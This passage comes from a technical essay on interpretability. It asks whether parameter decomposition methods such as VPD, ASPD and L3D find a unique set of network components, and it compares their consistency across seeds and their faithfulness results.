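But removing the joint-importance groups also disrupted unrelated text much more. If these groups contained many pieces that are important nearly everywhere, removing them would damage almost any prediction, including the one under test. Before treating the groups as mechanisms for brackets or pronouns, we would want to know how many such pieces they contain and whether the results hold when those pieces are excluded.

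## Whether one correct decomposition exists and what could single it out

When Bushnaq and colleagues introduced SPD in June 2025, they wrote of trying to hit "a very particular target in parameter space", as if each network had one correct decomposition. Bushnaq and colleagues were less sure in the VPD paper ten months later. They still found the idea of a single correct decomposition appealing and thought agreement between runs suggested it, but they also thought a network might have a whole space of equally faithful decompositions. In a footnote, they leave open whether networks other than toy models have "ground truth" mechanisms at all.

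The low similarity between the five VPD runs could mean that there are many valid decompositions, or that there is one and every run missed it. Suppose a true rank-one piece exists, and two runs approximate it with pieces whose similarity to each other is 0.283. If their errors are unrelated, each has a similarity of about 0.53 to the true piece, because 0.53 × 0.53 is about 0.28. If their errors point in exactly opposite directions, each could have a similarity of 0.80. So both runs could be closer to a common target than to each other, though they can't both be very close to it.

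### The argument from degeneracy

Neural networks are degenerate, meaning that many different settings of the weights compute nearly the same thing. Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey (2025), in *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition*, add that gradient descent tends to end at weights that can move freely in many directions, and that there are probably more such directions if only part of the data matters. VPD's developers think degeneracy helps explain why networks learn so well, since a good solution is easier to find when there are many. They suspect the same is true of decompositions, even under VPD's strict losses.

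Parameter decomposition starts from one fixed set of weights. Even if other weights would have worked too, it takes a separate argument to show that this set has more than one good decomposition. Similarly, many different programs can sort a list, but this doesn't show that there are many good ways to divide any one of them into subroutines.

Freedom in the network's weights can still create freedom in the decomposition. Let $n$ be a change to the weights that doesn't affect the output on any input. One component can contain an extra $n$ if another contains that much less, as with output directions that no later layer reads. If their masks are $m_1$ and $m_2$, the weights of the masked network change by $(m_1 - m_2)\,n$, which is harmless as long as $n$ still doesn't affect the output when parts of the network are missing. There are $C-1$ independent ways to shift $n$ among $C$ components,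 so 10,000 components would have almost 10,000 free numbers for every direction in which the weights can move freely. The real number is lower because rank-one components can't absorb every $n$.

This freedom changes the components' weights but doesn't produce a competing explanation of the network. A component does the same thing with or without the extra $n$, so comparing effects would show no difference between the two versions.

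Redundancy is more serious. Suppose that two pieces, A and B, each contribute 1 to an output that later layers cap at 1. Three ways of assigning the causal importances all guarantee the correct output, but they have different sparsity penalties:

| Importance of A and B | Lowest output under permitted masks | Penalty, $p = 2$ | Penalty, $p = 1$ | Penalty, $p = 0.4$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
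| 1 and 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 and 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.52 |

Early in VPD training, when $p$ is near 2, sharing importance among the pieces minimizes the objective. Once $p$ falls below 1, keeping only one piece gives a lower value, but the objective doesn't determine which piece to keep. Two perfectly trained runs could therefore attribute the same output to different parts of the network, and comparing what those parts do wouldn't resolve the disagreement.

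VPD's developers conclude that consistency is desirable, all else being equal, but that faithfulness to the network is probably closer to what people want from a decomposition. One advantage of faithfulness is that researchers can test it on a single run. In one such test, Bushnaq and colleagues replaced parts of the language model with their decomposed versions, and gave each replacement either the original activations or activations that earlier replacements had altered. Per-layer transcoders trained on original activations raised the cross-entropy by as little as 0.18 when tested on original activations, but by about 2.9 to 3.5 when tested on altered ones. Transcoders trained on altered activations had learned to compensate for each other's errors, and did badly on the original ones. VPD raised the cross-entropy by about 0.32 to 0.42 with either kind of activation.

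Tests like this exclude decompositions that work only under the conditions they were trained under, but any number of different decompositions could pass. It is unclear whether the five VPD runs would all pass equally well, because the published faithfulness results don't cover the other seeds. If all five did pass equally well, the argument from degeneracy would be much stronger.

### The case for consistency

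Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, make the fullest case for requiring agreement between runs. They write about sparse autoencoders, but most of their reasons apply to any decomposition. Other researchers can't replicate a finding about a feature if the feature doesn't appear in their run. The considerable work of labelling features is wasted if every new run needs new labels. Outsiders can't check published features against the data if that data is private, so agreement between runs is some reassurance that the features aren't accidents of one run. Song and colleagues also point out that people who steer a model, or delete features to make it forget something, already assume that the features are stable.

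Sharing one decomposition would largely address the first two concerns. If everyone downloads the same VPD run, they can check each other's findings and reuse the labels. But the findings would be about that run, and most of the labels would be lost as soon as someone improved the method or trained for longer. Sharing wouldn't help with private data at all.

Song and colleagues also tested whether runs that agree more with each other recover the true features better. They generated data from 16 known directions in eight dimensions, with at most three in use at a time, and trained sparse autoencoders on it from five seeds. To compare two runs, they matched the features one to one and averaged the absolute cosine similarities. TopK autoencoders, which keep a fixed number of features active, reached a similarity of 0.97 with the true directions, while standard ones reached 0.63. The similarity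 between seeds followed the same trend as the similarity with the true directions and ended at comparable values.

They explain the TopK result with Hillar and Sommer's uniqueness theorem. For this problem, the theorem's construction uses 940,800 (3 × 560²) examples, but 50,000 were enough to come close to the true directions. The theorem would require astronomical amounts of data for a VPD-sized problem, but much less may be enough there too.

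TopK autoencoders reached a similarity of about 0.80 between seeds on a language model's activations, and closely matching features tended to have similar explanations. That similarity is much higher than the roughly 30 per cent overlap others had reported for standard autoencoders, although the two measures aren't directly comparable. The difference suggests that some of the disagreement between runs comes from the choice of method.

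The synthetic experiment can't show that a language model has one true set of features. Its data came from a single known dictionary, and the TopK autoencoders had the right number of features and the right sparsity. Under those conditions, agreement between runs tracked how well they recovered the true features, but on real data runs could also agree because they share a bias. Song and colleagues call agreement a prerequisite for finding canonical units, not proof of having found them. Canonical units would also have to be complete and atomic.

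One could also require only some of the components to be consistent. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the sparse autoencoder features that recur across seeds carry most of the information that matters for reconstruction and for the model's predictions. The unstable features had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare surface patterns in the text. Pooling features from different seeds also produced more stable autoencoders without losing explained variance. If VPD behaves similarly, its runs may share a core of important components and differ in many minor ones, but the published averages can't show whether they do.

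### Many explanations of one small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether the usual standards for explaining a network allow only one explanation. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough that they could check every possible circuit, meaning every subset of neurons and connections that links the inputs to the output.

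They found 85 circuits that compute XOR perfectly when everything else is deleted, and an average of 536 ways to interpret each circuit's neurons as logic gates. They also worked in the opposite direction, choosing two algorithms for XOR and searching for neurons that respond to interventions exactly as the algorithms' variables would. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

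The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the width of the hidden layers increased from two neurons to five. No network had exactly one interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but the number stopped falling at about four gates. Preferring the sparsest circuit didn't single out one explanation either, and Méloux and colleagues doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject a completely different explanation.

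This is good evidence that reproducing the output doesn't determine an explanation. It is weaker evidence about VPD, which has a stricter standard. A circuit passed Méloux and colleagues' test if it worked with everything else deleted, whereas VPD requires the needed parts to work with any combination of the other parts left in. Many of the 85 circuits might fail VPD's test. Others would pass only because they contain a smaller circuit that passes, since adding parts to such a circuit can't break it. Repeating the count with VPD's standard would show how much it helps, and the network is small enough to check every circuit. Redundant copies could still leave more than one minimal circuit.

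Some researchers would also require explanations to describe something real. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) defines a valid mechanistic explanation as one that refers to real entities in the model, traces a causal chain step by step, and makes testable predictions. This definition would rule out a lookup table of invented components. But the two ways of splitting the identity matrix both consist of parts of the real weights, and neither set of parts seems more real than the other.

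Méloux and colleagues compare the situation to classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations describe different underlying entities but predict the same experimental results. The comparison suits components that differ only by mixing, because one can translate each description into the other. It doesn't suit two redundant mechanisms in different layers, because someone who knows about only the first copy can't work out that the second exists.

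### Using one decomposition when there are several

Whether uniqueness matters depends on what people do with the components. Méloux and colleagues note that someone who only wants to predict or control a network may not need a unique explanation.

An explanation of a single output can be correct even if the decomposition is not unique, provided it claims only that certain parts were enough to produce the output. With the redundant pieces above, one decomposition would identify A and another would identify B. Either piece is sufficient, but removing just one would not change the output. If the decompositions differ only by mixing, adding up the pieces that are active together gives the same explanation in each.

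The choice of decomposition affects which edits are easy to make. In the identity example, deleting $e_2e_2^\top$ stops the network from passing on the second coordinate, and no single deletion from the turned pair $aa^\top$ and $bb^\top$ does this. But anyone who edits a model can test the result, and if the test is thorough, it doesn't matter that another decomposition would have led to a different edit. VPD's developers used one decomposition to change by hand how their language model predicts emotions, without needing to show that the decomposition was unique.

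Deleting knowledge is riskier than this suggests. The masking losses don't test whether removing the needed components destroys an ability, and if A and B are redundant, deleting A alone doesn't remove the knowledge. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that, in interpretability generally, an identified mechanism may be one of several that jointly produce a behavior, and that even causally validating a mechanism doesn't guarantee control over the behavior.

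Variation between decompositions causes the most trouble when comparing two models. Suppose someone decomposes a model before and after fine-tuning and finds that many components have no close match. The same would happen with two decompositions of the unchanged model, so the missing matches are weak evidence of what fine-tuning changed. One would need to decompose each model with several seeds to see whether the decompositions differ more between models than between seeds. A shared decomposition of both models would avoid this problem. Cao and colleagues propose something similar but leave it to future work.

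Claims that a model lacks a mechanism are also vulnerable. If a search through one decomposition finds no component for a dangerous ability, another equally faithful decomposition might have one. The ability could be spread across several components in the first decomposition and concentrated in one in the second.

### Tying weights to activations

If the weights allow too many decompositions, more information about the network could narrow the choice. Activation-Supported Parameter Decomposition (ASPD), which Cao and colleagues introduced in September 2026, gets this information from the activations. It ties each piece of the weights to one feature of the kind a sparse autoencoder learns.

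An encoder reads the activation vector $r_t$ at position $t$ and returns a long list of numbers, $a_t$, most of which are zero. The vector comes from the residual stream, the main channel that carries information from layer to layer. The list has two uses. A decoder $d$ rebuilds $r_t$ from it, as in a sparse autoencoder. The same list also switches the rank-one pieces on and off, so that piece $c$ is active exactly when feature $c$ is. If $g_{t,c}$ is 1 for an active piece and 0 otherwise, the loss is

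$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{internal}} + \lambda_{\text{act}}\mathcal{L}_{\text{act}} + \lambda_{\text{sparse}}\mathcal{L}_{\text{sparse}},$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{internal}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\frac1T\sum_t \Big\lVert Wx_t - \sum_c g_{t,c}\,(v_c^\top x_t)\,u_c\Big\rVert^2\Big], \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{act}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\frac1T\sum_t \lVert r_t - d(a_t)\rVert^2\Big].$$

The internal loss is local, unlike VPD's reconstruction losses. In practice, instead of using a sparsity loss, Cao and colleagues keep only the largest feature values in each batch, so that an average of 32 features are active at each position.

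The activations constrain the pieces. Once we know which pieces are active on which inputs, finding their vectors is close to a regression problem, and varied data should leave much less freedom in choosing them than the matrix alone does. It is still unclear whether the activation features are unique. Song and colleagues' score of 0.80 for a similar type of autoencoder is encouraging, but features that are always active together can still mix.

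ASPD also drops two of VPD's constraints: its pieces don't have to add up to the weight matrix, and they don't have to work when inactive pieces are partly left in. It can therefore learn the eight-piece version of the identity matrix that VPD's masking losses rule out, since both reconstruction losses are zero when only the piece that matches the input is active. Two pieces that are always active also give zero loss, so the choice between eight narrow pieces and two broad ones depends on how many features the user provides and how many may be active.

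ASPD may inherit the granularity problem of activation dictionaries. The user chooses the number of features as well as the L0 of 32. Cao and colleagues trained part of the method with nested dictionaries, which may reduce splitting, but their experiments and appendices don't compare seeds or dictionary sizes. Their analysis of GPT-2 small suggests that dictionary size matters. They found a piece for "token following a name" but none for "token after John", and they expect that more pieces per matrix might reveal finer ones. They also found several pieces that seemed to respond to a token after a name, and they mention feature splitting as a possible cause.

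#### Results against VPD

ASPD is the method that beat VPD in Cao and colleagues' odd-one-out test, which gives the intruder score below. The table adds their other results for Gemma-2-2B, where they decomposed an MLP output matrix into 36,864 pieces:

| Test | ASPD | VPD | Chance level |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Intruder score (higher is better) | 0.62 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Overlap between pieces (lower is better) | 0.03 | 0.44 | not given |
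| Match in meaning with the affected feature | 0.30 | −0.02 | 0 |
| Precision of single-feature edits, relative to random edits | 2.7 | 0.5 | 1 |

The overlap between two pieces is the number of distinct tokens that activate both, divided by the number that activate at least one. If each piece responds to 100 tokens, an overlap of 0.44 means they share 61, and 0.03 means they share about six. In the third test, a judge compared the text that activates a piece with the text that activates the output feature it affects most. The output features came from a separately trained autoencoder.

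The edits are less precise than they may seem from the last row. When Cao and colleagues deleted ASPD pieces to change one output feature of Gemma-2-2B, only 1.3 per cent of the total change in feature activations was in that feature. Their best result for a single feature was 5.3 per cent, on Qwen-3-8B. The rest of the change was spread over tens of thousands of other features, so the targeting is still far better than random.

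The first two rows measure interpretability and redundancy, and neither is evidence of uniqueness. Two ASPD runs could both score 0.62 and 0.03 without sharing a single piece. This is plausible. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, sparse autoencoders whose directions barely move from their random starting values score almost as well as fully trained ones on several common evaluations. Because the seed sets those starting values, the directions would almost necessarily differ between seeds.

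People who want components that are easy to recognise may even need a different decomposition of the same matrix from people who want components they can safely remove. Cao and colleagues also trained a transcoder on each matrix, treating its encoder and decoder vectors as read and write vectors. Adding a version of VPD's random-mask loss lowered the intruder score from 0.60 to 0.22 on Qwen-3-8B and from 0.54 to 0.18 on GPT-2 small, though the loss may simply have had the wrong coefficient.

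### Decomposing gradients instead of weights

Chrisman and colleagues changed what the method decomposes. Their method, local loss landscape decomposition (L3D), looks for directions in which changing the weights would strongly affect the output on some inputs and hardly at all on others. For each input $x_i$, they pick the output $y_r$ for another random input as a reference. They measure the difference $D$ between the two outputs and compute its gradient with respect to the weights, which gives the effect of a small change to each weight. L3D then learns a set of directions from which a few can rebuild any of these gradients:

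$$\nabla_W D \approx V^{\text{out}}\,\Lambda\,V^{\text{in}}\,\nabla_W D.$$

$V^{\text{in}}$ measures how strongly each direction is involved, $\Lambda$ keeps the strongest ones and sets the rest to zero, and $V^{\text{out}}$ turns the result back into a gradient. The columns of $V^{\text{out}}$ are the learned directions, which Chrisman and colleagues call subnetworks. They have unit length and no preferred sign, and they don't sum to the weights.

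L3D can therefore find parts that VPD can't, and miss parts that VPD finds. In the function $y = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ with $w_2 = 0$, there is nothing in $w_2$ to remove, but changing it would affect the output, so L3D can assign it a direction. In $y = \min(1, wx)$ with $w = 3$ and $x = 1$, removing $w$ lowers the output from 1 to 0, but a small change to $w$ has no effect, so the gradient is zero. Because L3D picks out ways the network could easily change and VPD picks out what the network currently uses, both could be correct about the same network and still give different parts.

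The methods find similar decompositions on simple toy models. For the toy model of superposition with five features, L3D learned five subnetworks, one per feature, almost exactly parallel to the network's own feature directions. APD and SPD had also found one part per feature. In another toy model, which squares each of five inputs, Chrisman and colleagues allowed 3, 5, 10 and 15 subnetworks. Each subnetwork still handled a single input, and the larger runs had a few unused ones. This suggests, at small scale, that L3D doesn't split mechanisms when it has spare capacity, though they report no comparison of seeds. Their test on a small language model was mostly qualitative and left a reconstruction error of 40 per cent.

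### Whether different methods find the same components

Agreement between methods would be better evidence than agreement between seeds, because methods with different objectives are less likely to share a bias. Among toy models, APD and SPD agree about the toy model of superposition but not about the output matrix of the 100-function network. For pretrained models, nobody seems to have published a component-by-component comparison of two parameter decomposition methods. Cao and colleagues compare the methods' scores, and Chrisman and colleagues compare only their aims.

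The closest thing to such a comparison is Cao and colleagues' study of a well-known circuit in GPT-2 small. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model predicts "Mary". Earlier researchers had worked out which attention heads (the parallel units that make up an attention layer) are responsible, and what each does. Cao and colleagues found ASPD pieces with matching roles. In one head, for example, deleting a query piece for names and a key piece for tokens that follow a name removed the attention pattern described in the earlier work. But they used the known circuit to decide where to look, and it would be surprising to find no matching pieces among 442,368. A fairer test would give people the pieces without showing them the known circuit, and check whether they arrive at the same one.

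Cao and colleagues already have ASPD, VPD and transcoder decompositions of the same three matrices, so these could be compared directly without retraining the main methods. Each piece has a read vector, a write vector and a list of positions where it is active. One could match the pieces by any of these and count how many pairs agree on all three. Interpreting the result would require a second seed for each method, because a low match between ASPD and VPD would mean little if two VPD runs on Gemma-2-2B matched no better.
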